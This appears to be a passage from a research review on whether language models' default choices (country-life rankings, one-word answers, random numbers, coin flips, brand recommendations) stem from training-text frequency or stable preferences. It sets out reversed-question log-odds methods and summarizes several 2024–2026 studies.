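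Current models show little sign so far of having lost much rare knowledge. A steep decline since late 2023 would probably have shown up in Li's results on obscure questions, but better filtering and more training text could have offset a smaller one. Future base models look unlikely to collapse totally as long as developers keep their human text. A gradual loss of rare facts and ways of writing remains plausible. Measuring that loss would require training the same base model on web crawls from different years and testing it on facts whose frequency in each crawl is known. The experiments described here instead used two books, a set of Wikipedia articles, children's stories and small images.

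## How a frequency effect differs from a preference

An assistant might keep recommending one large charity because it knows little about small ones, or because it favors large ones. These two kinds of assistant should respond differently when a researcher reverses the question, supplies the missing facts or changes the training text.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares a tendency that comes from frequency with a stable preference, which persists across wordings and fits the model's other choices.

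| Test | Frequency effect | Stable preference |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often text mentions each option | Lean toward the option with more mentions | Lean in either direction |
| Reverse the question | Same option | Other option |
| Supply facts about both options, or train on more text about both | Weaker lean | Same lean, unless the facts matter to the preference |
| Test the base model | Lean already present | Lean present or absent |
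| Change the number of neutral mentions in the training text | Lean follows the new counts | Same lean |

If a model favors the better-known option, that alone is weak evidence for telling a frequency effect from a preference. People write a lot about things they like, so a model with good reasons for its choices would often favor the same option. Favoring the lesser-known option is more informative because it counts against a simple frequency effect.

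Comparing a model's choices, such as which brands it recommends, before and after post-training can show when a lean arose, but not whether it is a frequency effect or a preference. Pretraining text contains opinions as well as names, so a base model may already favor whatever writers praise. If a lean appears only after post-training, pretraining frequency can't be the whole cause, but the lean could still be a frequency effect because post-training examples also mention some things more often than others.

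New facts can change a sensible preference. For example, a model that values low overheads should switch to the smaller of two charities when it learns that the smaller one spends less on administration. Removing the charities' names as well leaves little room for name frequency to affect the choice. If the model still favors one charity, the reason is probably something in the descriptions.

Reversing the question is easy and separates the two explanations more clearly. Early in training, the 32B OLMo-2 model mostly chose the more frequent item whether the question asked for the larger or the smaller one. A preference for large things would not produce that pattern. But this test can't distinguish a value from a copied opinion. If writers often say that A is better than B, a model that only reproduces their statements will also choose A as better and B as worse.

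Changing the training frequencies is the most direct test of what caused a model's lean toward A, but it requires training a new model. The added mentions of A also have to be neutral, because a thousand extra pages praising A would change the opinions in the text as well as how often A appears.

### The reversed-question calculation

When a model has both kinds of lean, its answers to a question and its reverse can show how large each one is. Let F be the log-odds that it chooses A as the better of two options, and R the log-odds that it chooses A as the worse. Log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a probability of 50% is 0, 70% is 0.85 and 30% is −0.85. Suppose that frequency adds the same amount f to both, while the value the model gives A relative to B adds v to the first and subtracts v from the second:

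F = f + v and R = f − v.

Solving for the two parts gives

f = (F + R)/2 and v = (F − R)/2.

| A chosen as better | A chosen as worse | F | R | Frequency part f | Value part v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.85 | −0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 60% | 1.39 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

The first and second models both choose A as better 70% of the time, but the first does so entirely because of frequency and the second entirely because of value. The third model usually names A whichever question it gets, but value also makes it somewhat more likely to choose A as better. Frequency alone would make it choose A 71% of the time under either question, and value alone would make it choose A as better 62% of the time.

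These results depend on several assumptions. If A always comes first and the model favors the first position, that bias becomes part of f. Researchers should ask each question in both orders and average the log-odds. Averaging the percentages is less accurate. For example, if a model would choose A 70% of the time without position bias, a bias of 2 in log-odds toward the first position changes this to 95% when A comes first and 24% when it comes second. The average of these percentages is 59%, which has log-odds of 0.37, while averaging the log-odds gives the original 0.85.

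The formula also requires the effect of frequency to be equally strong in both questions, and likewise the effect of value. Suppose the model doesn't value either option more, but frequency adds 1.0 to the log-odds in the "better" question and only 0.2 in the "worse" question. The formula then gives a frequency part of 0.6 and a value part of 0.4, though the true value part is zero.

The model also has to distinguish the reversed question from the original. If it treats "worse" as "better", a pure preference will look like a pure frequency effect. Researchers can check for this with pairs that have an obvious answer, such as a headache and a broken leg. The term f also includes anything that favors A under both questions, such as a name that fits the topic. To attribute f to frequency, researchers need to show that it grows with the ratio of mentions across many pairs.

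### Country rankings in *Utility Engineering*

The best-known claim that language models have stable preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave models two descriptions of the state of the world, asked which one the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times in each order. They then fitted a utility to every outcome, treating it as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², so that

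P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model's choices fit this formula well only if they are fairly consistent. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

Some of the outcomes were numbers of lives saved in different countries. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of people saved, and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. The full ranking, from most to least valued, was Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

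These ratios depend heavily on the slope a. If two countries have the same slope and their curves are a distance g apart, the exchange rate is e^(g/a). When g is 1.15, the rate is 10 to 1 at a slope of 0.5, but about 100 to 1 at a slope of 0.25. A modest lean toward one country can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate when a model's answers depend only a little on the number of people saved. The order of the countries is probably more reliable than the ratios.

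Total mentions don't even predict the direction of the ranking. English text presumably mentions the United States far more often than Nigeria or Pakistan, though Mazeika and colleagues give no counts and OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training text. OLMo-2's pretraining text mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, yet GPT-4o ranked Brazil higher. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with lives saved in Kenya, Ethiopia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Yemen near the top.

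Counting how often a country is mentioned near phrases like "lives saved" might explain the ranking better than counting all its mentions. People who write about saving lives often write about poor countries, so "lives saved" may appear near "Nigeria" more often than Nigeria's total mentions would suggest. A model that had learned this association could produce much of the ranking without valuing anyone's life more. Testing this would require counting such phrases in an open model's training text and comparing the counts with that model's choices.

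Mazeika and colleagues compare wordings such as "Which option do you prefer?" and "Which of these choices would you select?", but none of the wordings they describe reverses the question. The model should answer these two the same way whether its answer reflects frequency or preference. A proper reversal would keep the same outcomes and ask which one the model prefers less. Asking whose deaths would be worse doesn't work, because a model that valued Nigerian lives more would name Nigeria in response to both this question and the original, and the calculation would wrongly count that as a frequency effect.

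The closest thing to a reversed test is *KillBench*, a benchmark by the company White Circle in which models choose whom to target. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models targeted Americans slightly more often than Chinese people, and GPT-4o, when choosing whom to save, tended to put Chinese lives first. This looks more like a value than a frequency effect, which would lead models to pick the same country in both tasks. But the difference in *KillBench* is slight, the two tests used different models and prompts, and White Circle cautions that its results can't be traced to a single cause.

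The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, a 2026 follow-up to *Utility Engineering*, has the same gap. It ranks people, companies and countries using newer assistants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, which deals with position bias, but all nine questions are positive, such as which company the model trusts more to be a force for good. If a famous company ranks high, the dashboard can't show whether the model would also name that company when asked which it trusts less.

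*Utility Engineering* doesn't settle where the preferences come from either. Larger models had more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data is the reason. But they list only chat models for most of their experiments, so similar post-training could also explain the convergence.

### Objections to forced choices

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that GPT-4o produced its ranking because it wasn't allowed to answer that the lives were equally valuable. They had it compare the same 11 countries in both orders, using a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose the middle option every time. When they removed that option, leaving a four-point scale, a ranking of countries reappeared. They concluded that such answers result largely from how researchers ask, and that it is risky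 to treat them as biases built into the model.

The problem extends beyond GPT-4o. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models with "equal preference" and "depends" as extra options. When asked directly about their preferences, the models chose one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this objection. They argue that a model forced to choose can still express indifference by always picking the same letter. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often favored "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B". Averaging over both orders of the options turns this habit into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict the model's other choices much better. On this view, if GPT-4o were indifferent between countries, its averaged choices should have shown it. The researchers also note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people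 when asked outright.

Both results can be right. GPT-4o may have a weak lean that appears only when it has to choose, and post-training may have taught it to say that all lives are equal. The lean may have no effect when the model is free to treat people equally, though choosing the neutral option doesn't prove that the lean is absent. The original prompt was also ambiguous. It called the options "observations about the state of the world" and did not state that choosing one group meant losing the other, so a model could have treated the options as two pieces of news and picked the better one.

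Strong preferences should affect what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether models did better work when it was linked to an outcome they had assigned a high utility. It found no such effect in 8,400 blind quality comparisons, even though the paired outcomes differed substantially in utility. More than half of the comparisons were ties. The result suggests that a model can rank outcomes consistently without being motivated by them, though it doesn't show that the ranking came from frequency.

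Preferences also vary with the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models in five contexts, such as writing a news article or a video script, and found that the models' preferences shifted substantially. This is evidence against a single stable set of values. The shifts are equally hard to explain as a simple frequency effect, because each option appears in the training text the same number of times whatever the model is writing.

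### Frequent words in reward models

Reward models provide stronger evidence that frequency affects something like a preference. Developers train these networks on people's choices between responses, then use them to score new responses during reinforcement learning. The scores are supposed to measure how good a response is, regardless of how common its words are.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest", and compared the scores with each word's frequency in a general list of written and spoken English. The table shows how many of the ten models gave significantly higher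 scores to more frequent words.

| Question | Before controlling for sentiment | After controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Without a control for how positive or negative each word is, frequent words did better under both "best" and "worst" questions in most of the models, as a frequency effect predicts. But positive words tend to be more common in English, which could explain the result for "best". Adding the control removed the significant effect for "best" in eight of the ten models. For "worst", the same tendency would hide a frequency effect, since common positive words are bad answers, and the effect became slightly more widespread after the control.

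The evidence is therefore good for "worst", mixed for "greatest" and weak for "best". The control may also have hidden some real effects, because it can use only words with a sentiment rating, which leaves less data. The table counts significant results but doesn't give effect sizes, so it can't be used to calculate f and v.

Christian and colleagues compared the scores for "best" and "worst" by adding and subtracting them, much like the calculation above. Some answers scored high on both questions, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every stranger has a life as complex as one's own. "Sonder" is rare, so frequency can't explain its high scores. Many other tokens scored low on both. Both scores probably depend partly on how suitable a word is as an answer to any question of this kind, and common words may have an advantage there too.

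### Preferences that begin in frequency

Christian and colleagues compare their result to the mere-exposure effect in psychology, in which people come to like things more as they encounter them more often. Someone who grows fond of a song after hearing it fifty times really does like it, even though repetition was the cause. Similarly, a model's lean may not be superficial, even if it began with frequency.

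Post-training could turn a frequency effect into a preference. Christian and colleagues suggest that the effect of word frequency may carry over from base models to the reward models built on them. If developers then trained an assistant with such a reward model, the assistant would earn higher rewards for common words and perhaps for familiar names. The researchers did not train any assistants, so this remains a hypothesis. They also say it is unclear how the effect would interact with the usual penalty for moving too far from the model that training started with.

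An assistant could also learn from text that well-known organizations are usually trustworthy. It would then pick the famous supplier when asked which is better and the obscure one when asked which is worse, so the reversed-question calculation would correctly classify its lean as a value. Retraining the model on text that mentioned all suppliers equally often might remove the lean, which would correctly show that it came from frequency. For a company that lets the assistant choose its suppliers, the result of the reversed-question calculation matters more, because it describes how the assistant will choose.

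## One-word choices and simulated coin flips

When a model recommends a supplier, it may be repeating facts and opinions about that supplier as well as a familiar name. A request such as "Name a tree" removes most of the influence of facts and opinions, because hundreds of answers are correct and people seldom argue in writing that one tree is a better answer than another. If how often a word appears in text is enough to explain a model's default choices, the effect should be easy to see here.

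*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested 105 language models, most of them assistants, on 96 requests of this kind. Each model answered each request eight times, with one word each time. Parikh compared the words directly instead of having another model judge whether two answers were similar.

The models mostly gave the same answers. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "carrot" 92% for vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word accounted for at least 80% of answers. The median share for a category's top answer was 58%, and the least concentrated category was virtues, where "honesty" led with 23%. When the request was only "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity", followed by "apple" with 5%.

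This agreement held without the one-word rule, with "oak" still coming first in 95% of replies. The rule did matter for people's names. Picasso was the most common painter in one-word answers, but Vincent van Gogh led when models could write more.

### The surprisal score

Parikh scored how unusual each model's answers are. If the other models gave answer a in a category n(a) times, out of N answers in total, then

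surprisal(a) = −log₂[(n(a) + 1)/(N + V)],

where V is the number of different answers, including the model's own. Adding 1 to each count keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave.

Suppose the other 104 models name 832 trees, 790 of them oaks, and the answers include 15 different trees. "Oak" scores 0.1 bits, a tree the other models named four times scores 7.4 bits, and one they never named scores 9.7 bits. A model's overall score is the average across its answers, and each extra bit means its answers are typically half as likely among the other models. Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model.

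A high score can mean that a model has different favorites or only that it samples widely. Claude Fable 5 named gouda all eight times it was asked for a cheese, while most models named cheddar. WizardLM-2 scored 3.04 at the normal temperature but 0.94 at a temperature of 0, so its most likely answers were conventional. When models don't give the most common answer, they tend to give the same alternative. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan.

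### Testing word frequency

To test whether models simply name common words, Parikh looked up every answer in a general list of word frequencies. The answer models gave most often was also the most common English word among the answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is about three times as common in English as "carrot", but only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers were "potato". "Serendipity" ranked 113th in English frequency among the 122 words that models picked.

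Parikh also calculated that if models chose among these answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have an average share of 12%. Its actual share was 63%. This gap is weaker evidence than the 14 categories, because post-training or a low temperature could concentrate frequency-based choices on the most likely answer. At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 3 to 1 for "potato" over "carrot" become 9 to 1. This effect can explain why one answer dominates, but the more frequent word, "potato", would still be the favorite.

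Within categories, more frequent words still tended to be chosen more often. The average rank correlation was +0.30, and it was positive in 82 of the 95 categories where Parikh could calculate it. Across categories, however, the top answer's share was almost unrelated to how common that answer was (a correlation of +0.08).

These results make sense if frequency mainly determines which answers are available. A model can't name a tree it has never learned about, and it will seldom name one that it barely associates with the word "tree". Oak, pine, maple and palm all appear often enough to be available, so a few million more mentions of one of them won't necessarily make it the most common answer.

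A general word list also measures the wrong frequency for a next-token predictor. It counts every mention of "potato", whereas a base model learns which words follow a particular context, such as "name a vegetable". "Potato" is three times as common as "carrot" overall, but if 1 in 1,000 mentions of "carrot" presents it as an example of a vegetable and only 1 in 10,000 mentions of "potato" does, "carrot" is more than three times as common as an example. Parikh did not count such phrases, so the test rules out overall word frequency as the explanation for the model's choice, but not frequency in context.

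Words with several meanings are another problem because they can skew the results for or against the frequency explanation. Parikh argues that they favor it, presumably because the count for "rose", for example, includes its use as a verb. But if even one model names "plane" as a tree, its count in the list includes every use of the word for an aircraft, and "oak" can no longer be the most frequent answer.

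When asked for a gemstone, models said "diamond" 30% of the time. When 44 of those models were asked for "a precious stone" instead, they said it 88% of the time. How common the word is in English doesn't change between the two requests, so the difference shows how much the wording of a request matters.

### Comparison with people

People also have favorite examples, but they agree less than the models do. Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 categories with those from a study from around 2004, in which American undergraduates listed as many examples as they could. Only each person's first answer was used. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the categories. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Only 31% of people named an oak first.

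Parikh also gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with complete human data, because eight answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from eight people. The models' top answer then received 75% of their votes, while the people's top answer received 34% of theirs. The two groups had the same top answer in only five of these categories, though 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one person had given.

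The models rarely gave some common human answers. Among people, 14% named orange as their first fruit, but the models gave it in only 3 of 828 answers. For countries, 66% of people named the United States, where they lived, but the models named it in only 2 of 820 answers. This is hard to explain by frequency, because English text presumably mentions the United States more than any other country. The one-word rule may have discouraged a two-word name, though.

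### What supervised fine-tuning changes

Some developers publish a version of their model after each stage of training, so Parikh could check when the common answers appear. The table shows how often each version gave the most common answer among the 105 models.

| Stage | OLMo 3.1 32B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 25% | 5% |
| After SFT | 54% | 37% | 22% |
| After DPO | 58% | 43% | 19% |
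| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 42% | 18% |

SFT makes the largest difference in all three, but part of that difference comes from learning to answer the question at all. To separate out that part, Parikh compared the probabilities that each base model gave to about six leading answers per category. The base models already ranked the top answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, SFT left this figure at 68% but raised the top answer's share of the leading answers' combined probability from 44% to 58%.

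A base model already favors many of the answers that assistants give, even though those answers are seldom the most frequent words. The model learns only from text, so its ranking must come from something in that text other than plain word counts. The obvious candidate is how often a word appears in a given context. Some of the text may be answers written by earlier assistants.

"Serendipity" has a different history. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never picked it in 199 attempts. After SFT it was the top answer, at 14%, but DPO and reinforcement learning cut that to 7% and then 2%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, but some of those show a simulated tool that returns random words, most often "serendipity". The model may have learned the word from those examples, but Parikh did not retrain it without them. The two smaller models in the table didn't pick "serendipity"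 at any stage.

Later training can also spread answers out again. DeepSeek V3.2 descends from the same base model as an earlier release, V3-0324. The earlier release gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while V3.2 did so in only seven. Their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories, so pretraining frequency alone can't determine a model's defaults.

### Rivers, thieves and sandwiches

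Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that SFT reveals and strengthens agreement that already exists in the base model. They first had OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, and found the answers already very similar after SFT. But they did not test base models on these requests, and they measured similarity with an automatic score. Parikh cites a reanalysis of related work in which such a score counted 20% to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers as similar.

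Their experiments with metaphors are more informative. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics they later tested. They then asked it for 100 metaphors about each topic. When they fine-tuned all the model's parameters, 57% of its metaphors for time were about a river, although no training metaphor used one. Adding a single river metaphor to the training data raised this to 90%. Adding one that compared time to a sandwich produced no metaphors about sandwiches.

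Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a pattern but not introduce one. That is too strong, because SFT did introduce the sandwich when they repeated its example five to seven times. "Serendipity" in OLMo may be another pattern that SFT introduced, although 0 out of 199 doesn't rule out a base rate of about 1%.

They also prompted base models directly. Given only "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama 3.1 8B produced varied continuations that compared time to things such as a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same sentence, 87% of Llama's metaphors were about a river. With the same opening, 85% of OLMo 3 7B's metaphors and 76% of Qwen3 8B's called time a thief. The opening probably signals that an assistant is speaking, and the metaphor could also come from assistants' answers in the pretraining text.

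A prompt without an assistant's voice can have the same effect. Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 82% of cases after three familiar metaphors, such as calling life a rollercoaster, but in only 27% after three less conventional ones. The base model therefore has many possible distributions of answers, and the context determines which one appears.

Fortier and colleagues mention a preliminary finding that pretraining frequency alone doesn't predict which answers models converge on. They give no details and say they did not analyze the pretraining text directly, so the finding adds little to Parikh's test.

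### Random numbers

A request for a random number from 1 to 100 is unusual because the right distribution is known. Each number should come up 1% of the time, so favoring any number is an error. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, sent GPT-4o 200 separate requests of each kind, then repeated them while forbidding its most common answer.

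| Request | Favorite | Share | Favorite once the first is forbidden | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 37 | 52% |
| Number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 3 | 71% |
| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | K | 16% |

A model that simply followed frequency would be unlikely to make these choices. Jang and colleagues did not count numbers in any training text, but small and round numbers are generally more common in text, so such a model should favor 1, 2, 10 and 100. It should also favor E over G, because E is far more common in English.

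The favorite number differs between assistants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 every time, Llama 3.3 70B chose 53 in 89% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash chose 42 in 91%. DeepSeek V3.2's favorite was 1, which does fit plain frequency, but it chose 1 only 33% of the time. GPT-5.4 spread its answers over 59 numbers, and its favorite, 73, made up just 11% of them.

How often an answer appears in similar contexts could explain some of these choices. The number 42 may appear near the word "random" much more often than its overall frequency suggests, because it is a famous joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and programmers often use it to start a random number generator in example code. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) found that six post-trained models' choices changed with the language of the request, and attributed this to biases in the training text, again without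 counting frequencies in that text. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning often mentioned 42 or 73 as well-known choices. This suggests that the model associates those numbers with random choice, but the number it settled on while reasoning often differed from its final answer.

A model that favors one answer may still have learned the right probabilities. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a list of 20 draws or for the probabilities themselves, its answers came within 5 percentage points of the requested distribution. They measured the gap by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the target.

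### Random choices by base models

Base models come closer to a random choice. The table gives the total variation distance from an even split in Jang and colleagues' tests.

| Model | Fair coin, base | Fair coin, post-trained | Number from 1 to 5, base | Number from 1 to 5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

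For a coin, a distance of 0.05 means a split of 55 to 45, and a distance of 0.41 means 91 to 9. However, the base models did badly when the target was an uneven distribution over five numbers.

The comparison is flawed because the base models saw three solved examples and the post-trained ones saw none. Jang and colleagues therefore took the difference between the parameters of OLMo 2's base model and its SFT version and added it to the base model in steps, keeping the prompt the same. The average distance over five targets rose from 0.236 with none of the difference added to 0.317 with all of it, which the prompt can't explain. With each model's usual prompt, the distance was 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning, so DPO increased it about as much as SFT did. In Parikh's results, by contrast, SFT accounted for most of the change.

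West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that base models were better than post-trained models at generating random numbers and at games that reward unpredictable moves, such as rock-paper-scissors. When choosing numbers, the post-trained models particularly favored 7.

But the random numbers a base model favors depend on how its answer begins. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, asked OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 for random numbers and began the answer in 100 different ways, from "drum roll" to "According to my calculations". For a random digit, one opening made a base model favor 7 and another made it favor 1. After SFT, the opening hardly mattered, and all 100 distributions resembled a single one that the base model had already produced. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly moved more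 probability onto that distribution's common answers.

Samanta and colleagues liken this to a liquid that crystallizes around a seed. The collapse onto one distribution is clear, but the evidence that the base model already contained that distribution is weaker. As the seed, they chose the one of 100 base distributions that was closest to the SFT results, and the best of 100 candidates will often look like a good match. A seed from one model family also predicted the other's results, but the two families had closely related post-training recipes, so this check is not fully independent.

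### Coin flips that alternate too often

Sequences of coin flips allow a more detailed test because psychologists have studied for decades the errors people make when inventing them. People avoid long runs and switch between heads and tails about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a fair coin. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) asked six post-trained models to flip 20 coins and found the same errors, usually in a stronger form.

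Eight flips contain seven chances to switch between heads and tails, so a fair coin switches 3.5 times on average. Most of the models switched about five times, or roughly 70% of the time, even at high temperatures. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4 often alternated perfectly. More than 94% of the models' sequences started with heads, compared with about 80% of people's. The phrase "heads or tails" may contribute to this, although mentioning tails first in the request had different effects on different models.

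Memorized examples can't easily explain the alternation, because text contains few sequences of coin flips. Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched for sequences of at least ten flips in 500,000 documents each from C4 and Wikipedia and a million from Dolma, another pretraining collection. They found at most two in any collection. A search of 115,000 posts from a statistics forum turned up 13 genuine sequences, with 161 flips in total.

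The researchers also counted pairs of the letters H and T in six large collections of text. After an H, the next letter was another H between 62% and 81% of the time. A model that copied these counts would repeat heads too often, whereas the models repeat heads too rarely. The models therefore don't follow the overall frequency of these pairs. But the letters came mostly from computer code, and none of the 2,202 documents the researchers examined mentioned coin flips near them, so the counts are poor evidence of how people write about coin flips.

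### A learned idea of randomness

A model could instead have learned from text what people think randomness looks like. Writers make up random-looking strings, explain why a run of heads seems suspicious and describe the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is due after several heads. In the 13 forum sequences, the flips switched between heads and tails 58% of the time, a rate similar to that in sequences people invent. A model would not need to see many such sequences if it could generalize from the explanations.

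The alternation doesn't depend on coins, which is the best evidence for a general idea of this kind. Van Koevering and Kleinberg described the task in eight ways, including dice, random walks and strings of binary digits, and all six models tested switched too often under every description. The rate was highest when the models assigned patients to treatment or control. Llama 3.1 switched 80% of the time on that version, although two-way sequences in clinical text switched only 33% of the time. The researchers suggest that language about balanced groups and assigning "every other patient" may be responsible.

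GPT-4o's choice of numbers fits the same explanation. The numbers 7, 3 and 37 are odd, not round and not at the end of the range, which makes them look more random than 50 or 100. When the researchers forbade 42, the model chose another number that looks random rather than one that is common in text. This is only an interpretation, because 37 could also have its own association with random choice, and the explanation doesn't account for DeepSeek V3.2's preference for 1.

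The idea doesn't hold for every way of writing the answer, though. When Llama 3 wrote its flips as separate letters, it switched 65% of the time. When it wrote them as one unbroken string, it switched only 38% of the time, so it repeated the previous result too often. Llama 3.1 changed in the same way, while GPT-4 still switched too often. Unbroken strings of H and T may resemble code in which repeated letters are common, but nobody has tested that explanation.

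Llama 3 also began 97% of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads. That opening is less common in the text collections than heads, tails, heads, tails, and Llama 3.1 doesn't show the same pattern, even though both models split text into tokens the same way. Neither letter frequency nor a general idea of randomness explains such a specific pattern, and Van Koevering and Kleinberg could not find its source.

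It is also unclear whether this idea of randomness comes from pretraining. Van Koevering and Kleinberg tested no base models on sequences. Jang and colleagues asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B for lists of 20 coin flips, and almost exactly half of the flips were heads, but they did not report how often the flips switched between heads and tails. The even split doesn't answer this question, because a perfectly alternating sequence is also exactly half heads.

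## Recommendations of brands, news sources and programming languages

People write a lot of advice about running shoes, browsers and newspapers, so a model that recommends a brand can draw on that advice as well as on how familiar each name is. It has hardly any such advice to draw on when asked to name a tree. If familiarity alone determined the answer, the model would give the same brand whether it was asked for a recommendation or for any example.

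### Naming a brand and recommending one

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, tested this on 102 models across 42 categories of products and services. Three of the requests limited the reply to one name: "Name a running shoe brand", "Choose a running shoe brand" and "Can you recommend a running shoe brand?" In a fourth version, Parikh asked for a recommendation without that limit and then asked, "Which one would you pick?"

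The table shows how far the answers moved from one request to the next.

| Request | Answers that match the model's own usual answer to "Name" | Categories, out of 42, where the models' top brand differs from "Name" |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 89% | 0 |
| Choose | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend | 57% | 16 |
| Recommend, then pick | 31% | 26 |

When models picked a brand instead of naming one, their top answer changed from Nike to Brooks, from Chrome to Firefox, from Delta to Singapore Airlines and from Google to DuckDuckGo. The brands they named were market leaders, while those they picked were mostly smaller brands with a specialist following, plus a few expensive ones, such as Hermès instead of Chanel. Chance doesn't explain these changes, because when the "Name" answers were split in half, both halves had the same top brand in every category.

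The models still usually listed the market leaders. A model's usual answer to "Name" appeared in 83% of its lists of recommendations. When it appeared, it came first 60% of the time, but the model picked it only 37% of the time, little more than the 30% expected from a random choice among the listed brands. Different models tended to pick the same new brand, however, so the picks weren't random.

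These results rule out total mentions as the only cause, but frequency in context could still explain them. Chrome may appear in far more documents than Firefox, while Firefox follows the words "I recommend" more often, because people seldom need to recommend a browser that most people already use. A model that matched such text perfectly would name Chrome but recommend Firefox. Parikh did not count brands or phrases in any pretraining text, so the idea that the named brands are also the most frequent ones is an assumption.

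One category, AI assistants, is hard to explain by either kind of frequency. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models recommended it in 15%. The companies presumably train on much of the same web text, so the difference probably comes from the other data each company adds or from post-training. The pattern doesn't extend to all developers' products, since Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

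### Recommendations and measures of fame

In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared recommendations with outside measures of how well known each brand is. They asked six assistants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for up to five brands in each of five categories, with web search turned off. They had drawn up most of the list of competing brands beforehand, so they could see which ones the models left out.

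Many large brands never appeared in the models' recommendations, including Craftsman for cordless drills and L.L.Bean for hiking jackets. The recommendations only loosely followed salience, a market research measure of how readily a brand comes to mind. For example, the models often recommended Viking, which scored 70 on this measure, but almost never Disney Cruise Line, which scored 111.

This is weaker evidence against frequency than it appears, because salience measures what people remember rather than what appears in text. Press mentions and online conversation are closer to text counts, and both correlated positively with how prominently models recommended a brand. Google search interest was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.63. But these measures also correlate with one another, and none counts mentions in training data.

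The models had stored information about the brands they left out. When Malthouse and colleagues described a shopper's needs, such as a teacher wanting a practical jacket for field trips, Craftsman appeared in 35% of the drill lists and L.L.Bean in 5% of the jacket lists. When they used language from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81% for Craftsman and 89% for L.L.Bean. The right cue helped the models retrieve what they had stored, as it did with the rare facts that Gemini-3-Pro often failed to recall.

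Frequency should also affect how unequal the recommendations are. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, reasons that if frequency in text acted alone, a few brands would dominate recommendations even more than they dominate sales. Training assistants to give balanced answers should have the opposite effect. Across five industries, three systems mentioned the sampled brands at fairly even rates, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.30 (0 means complete equality). But an answer could name several brands, which evens out the rates regardless of how the systems were trained, and one of the systems searched the web.

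### Where in training the pick changes

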